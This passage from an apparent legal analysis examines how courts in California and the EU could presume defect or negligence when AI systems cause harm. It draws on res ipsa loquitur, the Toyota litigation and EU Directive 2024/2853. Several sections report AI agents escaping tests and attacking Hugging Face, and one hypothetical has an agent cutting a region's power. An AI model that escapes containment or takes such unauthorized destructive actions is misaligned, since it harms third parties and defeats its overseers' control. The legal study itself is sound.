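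SB 53 exempts the incident reports from public records requests. That exemption does not by itself stop a claimant from requesting the developer's copy in a lawsuit, and the reporting duty at least gives the claimant grounds to believe that a copy exists.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to go further and require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. The company had lobbied against the original bill, and one expert suggested that the proposal could also help it keep its lead by hindering competitors. He may be right, but the proposal would still address a real gap. Monitoring tends to generate records, although the law would also have to require companies to keep them.

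SB 53 also protects some of the people who know what the records contain. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, and in these suits the law does shift the burden of persuasion. If she proves by a preponderance of the evidence that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That standard is higher than a preponderance, so she should win even if jurors think it 60 percent likely that the company would have dismissed her regardless.

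This shifted burden applies only to the retaliation claim, so it does not directly help an injured outsider prove that a model was defective. It could help indirectly, because a safety employee who can speak without losing her job can tell the authorities which tests the company ran and where it stored the results. This part of the law protects only employees with safety responsibilities, so an engineer without them who came across a deleted log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute.

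### Trade secrets, privilege and the incentive not to test

Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping their weights and training methods secret, and a leak of the weights could be dangerous as well as costly. Courts can usually protect that interest without denying the claimant the evidence. A judge can restrict documents to outside lawyers and experts, or let an expert run tests on the developer's own computers so that the weights stay there. But the public and other victims may then never learn what the expert finds. A protective order should at least let the parties share evidence of a continuing danger with regulators.

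Privilege is harder to overcome because it applies even when the court can keep the records confidential. A company that puts its lawyers in charge of an incident investigation may be able to withhold their report and their interviews with staff. California's Evidence Code forbids jurors to draw any inference from a valid claim of privilege, a sensible rule because innocent companies consult lawyers too. But the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts. Agent transcripts, monitoring alerts and routine test results do not become privileged when an employee forwards them to a lawyer. In federal court, a party that withholds documents as privileged must describe them well enough for the opposing party to challenge the claim, so the opposing party at least learns that they exist.

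The most serious objection is that punishing companies for losing or withholding records will lead them to make fewer. Suppose a test has a 30 percent chance of finding a problem that would add $10 million to what a developer later pays in damages. The test then has an expected legal cost of $3 million on top of its price. A developer that cares only about liability will skip it unless the test is likely to save more than that by preventing harm, or unless skipping it is also expensive. An adverse inference that applies only to records the developer has made worsens the problem.

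The best reply is to attach a consequence to the failure to test itself. The Future of Life Institute's bill does this by directing courts to consider whether the developer tested its model adequately and whether it documented the methods, the results and any decision to release despite known risks. For this to work, the law has to specify which tests and logs are required. Under a general duty to keep "sufficient" records, a cautious developer would not know what to keep, and a careless one could argue years later that a two-page summary was enough.

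## Presuming a defect or negligence from an unexplained failure

A claimant who gets no useful records can still use the accident itself as evidence. Judges have long let jurors conclude that certain accidents would not have happened unless somebody had been careless or a product had been defective. This reasoning could let her prove breach or defect without the developer's alerts, staff messages and test settings.

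### Res ipsa loquitur

Lawyers usually trace this reasoning to an accident in Liverpool, where a barrel of flour fell from an upper window of Boadle's shop and hit a passerby named Byrne. Byrne remembered nothing, and no witness knew why the barrel had fallen, so the trial judge ruled that there was no evidence of negligence. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), four judges of the Court of Exchequer overruled him and awarded Byrne £50. During the argument, Chief Baron Pollock remarked that in certain cases *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). According to *The Law of Falling Objects* (2007), nearly all commentators consider this the first use of the phrase in negligence law.

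Boadle's lawyer objected that his client's servants might have taken the utmost care. Pollock argued from probability that a barrel "could not roll out of a warehouse without some negligence". Baron Bramwell relied on unequal access to evidence. He said the victim had no means of knowing what had happened, while Boadle knew the cause and chose not to explain it to the jury. People injured by AI systems can make Bramwell's argument with great force. Pollock's is much harder for them to make, because jurors know far less about how AI systems fail than jurors in 1863 knew about barrels.

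Access to evidence mattered even more in the Supreme Court of California's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra went under anesthetic to have his appendix removed and woke with a pain near his shoulder that developed into paralysis. He could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, or with what. The court said res ipsa loquitur requires that the accident be of a kind that ordinarily does not occur without someone's negligence, that something in the defendant's exclusive control caused it, and that the claimant did not contribute to it by any voluntary action. But the court accepted a right of control in place of actual control, and called on everyone who had been in charge of Ybarra's body or the instruments to explain themselves. At the retrial, those who had been present testified that they had seen nothing go wrong. The judge held them liable anyway, and an appeals court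 agreed. A developer that doesn't understand its own model could likewise be held liable for a failure, even if its staff testify honestly that they can't explain it.

Ybarra had good evidence that someone had made a careless mistake, since his surgery did not involve his shoulder. The court relaxed the control requirement but still required an accident that suggested negligence. It also declined to say how far its reasoning extended. All the defendants had been caring for the same patient, so the case is a poor guide to choosing among unconnected developers when any of their systems might have caused a harm.

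Courts disagree about the doctrine's effect. In most states it permits jurors to infer negligence without requiring them to, but *The Law of Falling Objects* notes that some courts have treated it as shifting the burden of proof. California's Evidence Code makes it a presumption that affects only the burden of producing evidence. A developer sued there could therefore defeat the presumption with credible testimony that it had been careful, but jurors could still infer negligence.

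### Product malfunctions

Product liability law has a similar rule for defects in section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of state law, which many courts follow. A jury may infer that a product was defective when sold, without proof of a specific defect, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. For example, if a new car's brakes fail on the drive home, the buyer does not have to find the faulty part. The European Union's revised rules go further and presume a defect after an "obvious malfunction".

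Even a visible malfunction may not be enough. Beglinger (2019), in *A Broken Theory*, argues that the doctrine fails patients injured in robotic surgery, and begins with Roland Mracek, a prostate cancer patient whose surgeon had to switch to other equipment after a surgical robot displayed error messages. The operation left Mracek with erectile dysfunction. He lost in the federal courts because he had no expert evidence that the robot was defective or that its failure, rather than the surgery itself, had caused his injury. Someone suing over a chatbot could lose for the same reason, because a transcript of bizarre answers is good evidence that the chatbot malfunctioned but may not show that the answers made the user ill.

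### When the maker must justify its design

California law gives claimants a stronger tool. Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped clear, but a piece of lumber hit him. He blamed the loader's design, including its lack of stabilizing arms, a roll bar and seat belts, while the maker blamed his inexperience. A jury sided with the maker, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). It held that a design is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits.

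Under the risk-benefit test, the claimant need only make an initial showing that the design caused her injury. The maker must then persuade the jury that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court placed the burden of persuasion on the maker partly because the cost and feasibility of other designs are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". That burden stays on the maker even after a plausible defense witness testifies, whereas a Thayer-type presumption would disappear.

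In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), the Supreme Court of California required little evidence of causation to shift the burden. A passenger thrown from her seat on a city bus could rely on her own testimony and on photographs showing no handrail within reach. In *Moreno v. Fey Manufacturing Corp* (1983), a man who had suffered an amputation only had to offer evidence that the design of a bumper, with a gap at its end, was a substantial factor in causing his injury. Because jurors can't picture the effect of different training on a language model the way they can picture the effect of a handrail, a claimant in an AI case may need expert evidence before *Barker* shifts the burden.

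Only a few other states shift the burden this way, and under the Third Restatement the claimant generally has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Product liability also requires a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a 14-year-old's suicide. *The Non-Product Defense* contrasts that ruling with decades of precedent holding that ideas and expression are not products. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that AI lawsuits have rapidly converged on product liability claims about how companies built and tested their systems and which safeguards they left out. But Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that product liability does not cover a model that escapes from a test during internal use. The attack on Hugging Face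 came from such a model, so the victim would probably have to rely on negligence.

### The Toyota cases

The closest precedent for an unexplained software failure is the litigation over Toyotas that allegedly accelerated by themselves. Toyota argued in 2010 that the owners had no case because they had not identified a defect, but Judge James Selna tentatively let them proceed (Los Angeles Times, *Judge will allow Toyota lawsuit to proceed*, 2010). Toyota later settled the claims for economic loss for about $1.6 billion (Claims Journal, 2013), but the claims for deaths and injuries remained.

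The federal road safety regulator asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes how its engineers searched the throttle software for errors and modeled its behavior mathematically. They also bombarded cars with electromagnetic radiation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. NASA found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations, but it added that this "does not mean it could not occur", as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. Toyota welcomed the findings but made a much stronger claim than NASA had, telling WardsAuto that its system was designed and tested so that uncommanded acceleration "cannot occur".

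NASA's conclusion rested partly on how often drivers complained. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) criticized the use of complaint and warranty data to judge whether electronic failures were common enough to be the cause. Complaints are a poor measure because NASA's own charts show them rising for all manufacturers after news coverage of Toyota. According to the National Academies, the regulator also sorted complaints by whether the driver had probably pressed the wrong pedal. A rare fault that left no trace would be hard to find in such data.

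The claimants' software expert, Michael Barr, spent more than a year studying Toyota's source code under tight security. He testified that corrupted memory could stop a software task that controlled the throttle, leaving the throttle open, and that the car's safeguards might not detect the failure. He also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the car's memory could correct its own errors. But the cars had kept no record that would prove such a failure had happened in a particular crash.

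Ida St. John, 83, was severely injured when her 2005 Camry crashed in Georgia in April 2009 (Fisk and Callahan, *Toyota Loses Bid to Get Acceleration Suit Thrown Out*, 2013). Judge Selna of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California let her estate's case go to trial in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (2013), even though the estate's experts could not identify the precise error that had opened her throttle. He held that a jury could infer a design defect from circumstantial evidence, including how the software might fail and what else could explain the crash. He also kept the failure-to-warn claim but dismissed the negligence and manufacturing-defect claims (Insurance Journal, *Toyota Must Face Trial in Federal Sudden-Acceleration Case*, 2013). The ruling is therefore much more useful to someone suing over a defective product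 than to a claimant who, like Hugging Face, would have to prove negligence.

An Oklahoma jury heard Barr's evidence that same month in *Bookout v. Toyota*. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had crashed in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before jurors could consider punitive damages, so no appeals court reviewed the jury's inference. The company soon began negotiating settlements in hundreds of other suits.

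Barr could read Toyota's code and point to a task that might fail, but an expert in an AI case would face billions of model weights that nobody wrote by hand or can read like code. But AI agents usually produce transcripts of what they did, whereas Toyota's software left almost no comparable record.

### A presumption of AI malfunction

Hiller and Sewell, two business law scholars, proposed in 2025 that courts adopt a rebuttable presumption of AI malfunction when an AI system is advanced, is opaque, and makes consequential decisions affecting individuals. The developer or vendor would then have to explain how the system makes its decisions. In discrimination cases, the presumption of malfunction would lead courts to presume that the system also has a disparate impact, meaning that it disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

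*Mobley v. Workday* illustrates the problem such a presumption is meant to solve. A rejected applicant sees only his own rejections, while the vendor can find out how its software treated everyone else. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's hiring software screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. His disparate impact claims survived a motion to dismiss in July 2024, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent (Chang, 2026).

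The proposal would not work well for catastrophic risk. Nearly every frontier model is advanced and opaque, so those two conditions would not separate faulty models from sound ones. The presumption would therefore depend on whether the model had made a consequential decision about an individual. Using a frontier model to screen job applicants or patients would meet that condition, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not, and neither would a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

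A legislature could extend the rule to harmful acts by AI agents, but developers would find the presumption harder to rebut than vendors of hiring software do. Hiring software makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, so a vendor can defend it by comparing how often it selects different groups. A developer accused of one catastrophic failure can't do that. And if the developer can't interpret its own model, a duty to explain the failure would work much like strict liability.

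None of the three conditions requires an unusual event either, whereas Byrne had to prove that a barrel had fallen on him.

### Whether AI has a baseline of normal behavior

An inference from malfunction requires some idea of how the system should have behaved. *Barker* explains that a manufacturing defect can be found by comparing the product with the maker's plans or with other units. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so comparing copies won't reveal a defect. But models generate text partly at random, so one copy might behave well 9,999 times and badly once, like the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes without explanation in *Barker*. An investigator could rerun the model many times in the same situation to learn whether a failure was rare or typical.

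Under the Third Restatement, a product malfunctions when it fails to perform as its maker intended. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, argues that this test works poorly for AI. The maker of an airbag intends it to inflate under specified physical conditions, so if the airbag follows the specification and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. AI developers give their safety measures goals such as "filter harmful content", so every harmful output counts as a malfunction, however good the filter. Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, calls the result a "perfection tax" on safety measures. He would instead ask whether the system performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning.

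That seems right for customers but less so for strangers. A developer should not be able to reduce its liability to other companies by announcing that its agents sometimes break into their computers.

Ramakrishnan's baseline suits third parties better. He would let courts find a malfunction when a model does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or when it violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. A claimant who proved this could take the question of breach to the jury without further evidence. Ramakrishnan adds that the claimant might struggle to find an expert, because many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, or rely on them for access to models. His rule would apply to negligence claims, so it could cover the attack on Hugging Face.

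The presumption would satisfy only the burden of production. Jurors would still have to decide whether the developer had been careless, and they would learn little about that from the fact that a human could go to prison for doing what the model did.

### Control and the user's prompt

Exclusive control is easy to show for an internal test, because the developer chooses the model, the prompt and the safeguards. After release, several parties may share control. With a hosted chatbot, the developer keeps the weights and logs, another company may write standing instructions and connect the model to its tools, and the user types the prompts. With an open-weight model, the developer may control nothing. *Ybarra* describes similar California cases about exploding bottles, in which a bottler could still face the inference after delivery if nobody had changed the bottle's condition. A claimant could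 compare a digital fingerprint of the weights with the original's to show that nobody had retrained the model, but she would still need evidence about the prompt and the tools.

Ramakrishnan thinks control does little to distinguish negligent developers from careful ones. He is right that a careful company controls its tests as fully as a careless one. But control still helps rule out other people as the cause.

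The most obvious other person is the user. In the suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, who was 16, OpenAI has argued that his misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. That would not necessarily defeat an inference of defect, because section 3 excludes only incidents that resulted solely from other causes, and *Barker* covers reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. If a chatbot encourages suicide in reply to an ordinary message, the message is a poor alternative explanation. But if a criminal spends weeks devising a jailbreak, or retrains an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, the failure is much weaker evidence against the developer. Courts tend to excuse a defendant for a third party's misuse only if it was unforeseeable, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, so the victim could still sue over inadequate safeguards, but she would need evidence about them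 beyond the accident itself.

### What incident data could show

Pollock could rely on common experience of warehouses, but nobody has comparable experience of frontier AI agents. The 44 cases of misbehaving agents that METR collected came from several big developers. Perhaps all of these developers were careless, or perhaps even careful ones cannot yet prevent such behavior. Early aviation raised the same difficulty. Many American judges at first refused to infer negligence from a plane crash because planes crashed for reasons that nobody understood. Judges became more willing to infer it as flying grew safer.

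Suppose developers run 1,000 risky agent tests a year, 200 with poor containment and 800 with good. Agents escape from 5 percent of the poorly contained tests (10 escapes) and 0.5 percent of the others (4 escapes), so 71 percent of escapes follow poor containment. One of those 10 would probably have happened anyway, since good containment also fails 0.5 percent of the time. Poor containment therefore caused about 9 of the 14 escapes, or 64 percent, and a court could reasonably say that such escapes ordinarily result from negligence.

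| Situation | Poorly contained tests | Escapes from them | Well-contained tests | Escapes from them | Share of escapes that follow poor containment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good containment works well | 200 | 10 | 800 | 4 | 71% |
| Good containment often fails | 200 | 10 | 800 | 16 | 38% |
| Poor containment is rare | 50 | 2.5 | 950 | 4.75 | 34% |

The numbers are invented, and the escapes are averages. When good containment often fails, most escapes happen to careful developers, even though poor containment is two and a half times as likely to allow an escape. When poor containment is rare, it is still ten times as likely to allow one, but so few developers use it that an escape is no longer good evidence of carelessness. If the industry becomes more careful, the inference from an escape to carelessness may weaken, and a claimant would need to show that the developer in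 question had skipped a precaution.

To make such a calculation, a court would need to know how many tests ended without an escape. Bonta's figure of over 80 losses of control does not include the number of tests OpenAI ran, and SB 53 requires developers to report only serious incidents. Legislators could require developers to report how many agent tests they run, what precautions they take in each, and every escape, including harmless ones, under a common definition. Someone independent should classify the causes, because developers might blame too many failures on bad prompts, as a carmaker might blame drivers for pressing the wrong pedal.

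Until such figures exist, the inference is safest when jurors can judge a failure from ordinary experience. For example, jurors could suspect carelessness without statistics if a developer's own rules required staff to disconnect a test from the internet and the agents got out through a connection someone had left open.

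## Presumptions in the European Union's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. It imposes strict liability, but an injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The 1985 rules had no presumptions on these points, although the EU's Court of Justice let national courts rely on circumstantial evidence in a vaccine case, *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017). The new rules give the injured person a right to evidence and five rebuttable presumptions.

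In a hypothetical case, an American developer releases an AI agent in March 2027, and by that summer the agent is helping to run Hungary's electricity network. One night it cuts off power to a whole region for three days, and a man who depends on a ventilator at home suffers brain damage. He sues the developer in a Hungarian court. Because the developer is outside the EU, he could also sue the company that imported the agent or the developer's authorized representative.

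### Who can sue, and for what loss

The man can claim because he is a natural person with a personal injury, which includes medically recognized psychological harm. People can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for work, and for the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work. The old rules made claimants bear the first €500 of property damage. *Neue Produkthaftung*, by the Austrian software maker Januschewsky (2026), notes that this deduction no longer applies. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The developer cannot exclude its liability by contract.

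The organizations that the outage hit have no claims of their own under the directive, because they are not natural persons. They include the electricity company, a hospital that had to move its patients, a factory that lost three days of production and a city that opened emergency shelters. A self-employed baker is a natural person, but she cannot recover for lost sales alone or for an oven she uses only for work. An insurer that has compensated the injured man can take over his claim, but it cannot recover what it paid to the factory under the directive.

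If the outage cost €500 million in total, and injuries and damage to private property made up €20 million of that, the directive would make the developer liable for 4 percent of the harm. These numbers are invented, but large infrastructure failures tend to cost businesses and public bodies a great deal. To recover those losses, they would have to sue in contract or under national tort law. The same limit matters for ordinary commercial AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for injuries to people, but not for money that the agent loses.

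### Which models count as products

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but under the European Union's directive it is one, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, information is not a product. The developer of a chatbot that gave fatal medical advice might therefore argue that the advice was only information. That argument would be much weaker if an AI agent had switched off the power.

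The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a model on a public repository is therefore usually exempt. A frontier developer that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services probably is not, since supplying something free of charge can still be commercial. Januschewsky tentatively takes a similar view of free tools on a company's website. It is also doubtful whether a model qualifies as open source if the developer publishes only the weights or forbids some uses of them.

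A company that builds a volunteer's model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects. Anyone who substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control and then puts it on the market becomes liable as its manufacturer, which would cover a firm that sells a version with the safeguards removed. But if a criminal downloaded a volunteer's model and used it directly, the victim would have nobody to sue under the directive.

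Internal testing is harder to classify. The directive applies only to products that a company has placed on the EU market or "put into service", meaning used commercially in the EU for the first time. "Manufacturer" includes a company that makes a product for its own use, so a developer that ran an unreleased model in its Paris office might have put it into service. If the developer tested the model on American servers and its agents broke into computers in Paris, a claimant would have to argue that this was a commercial use in the EU. The developer would bear the burden of proving that it had neither marketed the model nor put it into service, but this may not be difficult for a research prototype. Hugging Face could not have relied on the directive in any case, because it does not compensate companies for their own losses.

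### Getting the evidence

Article 9 covers disclosure, Article 10 the burden of proof and Article 11 the defenses. (In the Commission's original proposal of 2022 these were Articles 8 to 10, and some summaries still use the old numbers.)

The injured man must first present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The electricity company's records of the commands the agent issued might be enough. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents or attends the hearings.

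The developer may also have to compile or classify evidence into new documents, and the court can require it to present them in an easily understandable form. This is useful when the raw evidence consists of thousands of agent transcripts. A developer could not easily do what the insurers did in *Insurance Corp. of Ireland*, where they offered 4 million files for inspection.

Most of this is familiar to American lawyers, but in many European countries claimants could previously obtain very little evidence from their opponents. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new disclosure duty goes further than the country's existing rules. The paper also warns companies that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. A developer might therefore have to hand over messages in those countries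 that it could withhold in the United States.

Article 9 does not settle how specific a disclosure request must be, and it leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the electricity company refused to hand over its records, the man might struggle to show even that his claim is plausible.

### The five presumptions

| What the court must find | What it then presumes | Provision |
| --- | --- | --- |
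| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Article 10(2)(a) |
| The product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Article 10(2)(b) |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect | Article 10(2)(c) |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Article 10(3) |
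| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect, the causal link or both are likely | Defect, causal link or both | Article 10(4) |

#### Failure to disclose

If the developer refuses to disclose its transcripts, the court must presume that the agent was defective, whereas an American judge may choose whether to draw an adverse inference. The claimant does not have to show why the developer refused.

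But the duty covers only evidence at the developer's disposal, so a developer that had deleted its logs or never kept any could argue that it had nothing to disclose. Unless national law penalizes the destruction of evidence, a developer with damaging logs might do better to delete them early than to refuse to produce them later. The directive is weaker here than the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which allows an inference when records are missing for any reason.

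#### Breach of a safety requirement

This presumption partly closes that gap. According to the recitals, it applies when EU or national law requires a product to have the means to log its operation and the product lacks them. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires high-risk systems, including those used as safety components in electricity supply, to log events automatically. But Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that an amending package delayed a core part of the act. The duties for such systems now begin in December 2027, a few months too late to help the man in the example.

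The AI Act also imposes duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it identifies partly through a presumption based on the computing power used in training. A claimant could argue that a developer that neglected these duties had breached a mandatory safety requirement. It is uncertain whether she would succeed, because the presumption of defectiveness covers only product safety requirements intended to protect against the damage she suffered. A duty to reduce the risk that a model escapes human control might qualify, but a duty to file a report on time probably would not.

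#### Obvious malfunction

The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An agent that cuts off a region without any instruction looks similar. If the agent had instead disconnected a few lines to protect the equipment and misjudged the effect, the malfunction would be much less obvious, and the court would again have to ask how a competent agent should have behaved.

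The presumption is also less useful when a criminal is involved. The recitals limit reasonably foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which seems to exclude a hacker who takes over the agent. The injured man might then lose the presumption, but he would still have a claim, because a weakness in cybersecurity can itself be a defect and the directive forbids courts to reduce a developer's liability on the ground that a third party also contributed to the damage.

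#### Typical damage

Once the man has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused his injury if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Courts are to judge this mainly from similar cases. There are many cases of faulty control software causing power cuts, and of power cuts harming people who depend on medical equipment. The presumption is weakest for kinds of catastrophe that have not happened yet. If an AI system had helped someone make a new pathogen, for example, a claimant would have few similar cases to cite.

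Article 10(3) presumes a causal link only if the defect has been "established", and it is unclear whether a presumed defect is enough. If it is, a court could presume the defect and then the causal link against a developer that refused disclosure, without the claimant proving either directly. Otherwise, the claimant would still have to prove the causal link by other means.

None of the five presumptions establishes whose agent caused the harm, so the man still has to prove that this developer's agent cut the power. If he asks a distributor to name a liable company in the EU or its own supplier, and it cannot do so within a month, the distributor can itself become liable. This helps him only if he knows which product harmed him.

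### When proof is excessively difficult

The fifth presumption applies when the developer has disclosed its evidence and the claimant still cannot prove her case, typically because the technology is too complex. The recitals give as examples machine learning and cases in which she would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove the difficulty or explain which features of the system cause it.

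She must also show that a defect is likely, that the causal link is likely, or both, depending on which she has difficulty proving. Having to show only that these are likely helps her because many European courts ordinarily require a high degree of probability. Suppose a court normally requires 90 percent certainty, and the man's experts persuade it that there is a 60 percent chance that the agent was defective and, if it was, a 60 percent chance that the defect caused the outage. He would lose on both points under the normal rule. Under Article 10(4) he would win on both unless the developer rebutted the presumptions, even though the chance that a defect caused the outage is only 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6).

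The directive does not define "likely". If it means more likely than not, the presumption adds little in Ireland, where courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities. It would add more if a 40 percent chance could be enough, but then courts would hold many makers liable for sound products. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide. It may also have to rule on the other condition, "excessive difficulties". Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had proposed less demanding language, even though the directive generally forbids member states to be more generous to claimants.

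### Rebuttals and defenses

Article 10(5) lets the developer rebut any of the presumptions but does not specify how strong the rebuttal must be, so the choice between Thayer's view and Morgan's arises in Europe too. The recitals explain the fifth presumption as a way of "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof", which suggests that the developer only has to raise enough doubt. But German civil procedure normally requires the opponent of a statutory presumption to prove the contrary, which is close to Morgan's view. Until the Court of Justice rules, the same engineer's testimony might be enough to rebut a presumption in one member state but not in another.

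The developer bears the burden of proving the defenses in Article 11. It can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect came from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. This exception is important for hosted models, which developers change frequently.

The most important defense for AI is the state-of-the-art defense, also called the development risk defense. A developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible, regardless of what the developer itself knew. For a product that remains within the developer's control, the relevant period continues after release. If researchers published a method for detecting the agent's flaw in May 2027, and the outage happened in July,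 the developer could hardly rely on what people knew in March.

According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm, so the unpredictability of frontier models is a poor excuse for a developer. But courts will have to decide how specifically to describe the defect when they ask whether anyone could have discovered it. Everyone in the industry knows that agents sometimes ignore instructions, but perhaps nobody could have found the flaw that made this agent cut the power. If courts accept the more specific description, the defense could defeat many claims about novel failures, and the presumptions would not help claimants.

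Member states can restrict the defense. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. Hungary limits it only for certain medicines, so the developer in the example could use it there. Under Article 18, a state could remove the defense for frontier AI models if it showed that this was proportionate and in the public interest. It would have to notify the Commission and might have to wait six months before doing so.

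### The position on December 9, 2026

The old rules continue to apply to products that companies placed on the market before December 9. The directive originally left products released on that day uncovered, but a correction in May 2026 fixed this. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that later changes can bring an older product under the new rules. The change has to be a substantial modification, such as one that alters the product's purpose and creates a new hazard, so a routine security patch would not normally qualify. Replacing the model behind an existing chatbot with a much more capable one may well qualify.

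Many member states will miss the deadline. Less than four months before it, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law, according to Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on October 8, and that the law was in the official gazette by October 27. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4.

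A claimant in a member state that has missed the deadline for transposing a directive generally cannot invoke it directly against a private company. She can ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Neither option is a good substitute for an explicit presumption in legislation that the court must apply.

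### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the claims that the product rules leave out. It would have applied to fault-based claims, which companies and public bodies can bring as well as individuals. The directive would have changed how claimants prove fault and causation under national law, without creating a new right to compensation.

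The disclosure rule in the proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to preserve and hand over evidence about high-risk AI systems. A victim could have sought such an order even before suing, if her claim was plausible and the company had already refused her request for the evidence. If a defendant in a lawsuit then disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

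The proposal's other presumption concerned causation. A fault-based claim about an AI system has two causal steps, from the defendant's fault to the system's behavior and from that behavior to the damage. The court would have presumed the first step if the claimant proved three facts: that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent such damage, that the breach had probably influenced the system's behavior, and that the behavior had led to the damage. The proposal expressly allowed the court to rely on a breach that it had presumed because of non-disclosure. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court also found the first step excessively difficult to prove.

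If a European company had suffered an attack like the one on Hugging Face, this presumption would have addressed one of its hardest problems, showing that the agents would have behaved differently if staff had stopped the test. But the company would first have had to prove that continuing the test was a breach. The disclosure rule would probably not have helped with that, because an unreleased research prototype is unlikely to count as a high-risk system. A September 2024 study for the Parliament recommended widening the scope to include general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's page *AI liability directive*.

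Opponents thought the proposal would mostly add rules. The Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, who drafted an opinion for the Parliament's internal market committee, called it "premature and unnecessary" because the AI Act and the new product rules had not yet taken effect. He also criticized the Commission for relying on hypothetical cases, according to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*. This criticism was fair at the time but is much weaker after the summer of 2026.

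Axel Voss, the German center-right MEP in charge of the proposed AI liability directive, thought its main benefit would be bringing together 27 national liability laws, and he was willing to drop it if it added no value for businesses, consumers or member states (Stieffatre, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). When the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, he warned of a "Wild West" approach (Bird & Bird, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*).

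The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on October 6, 2025, because it thought agreement among governments was unlikely (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). The directive's supporters blamed pressure from the technology industry. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* also mentions such pressure, but argues that the directive had always been "on shaky ground". Fault-based claims over AI are therefore left to national tort law (Baker McKenzie, 2026). A factory in the blacked-out region would depend on whatever help its own country's courts give claimants.

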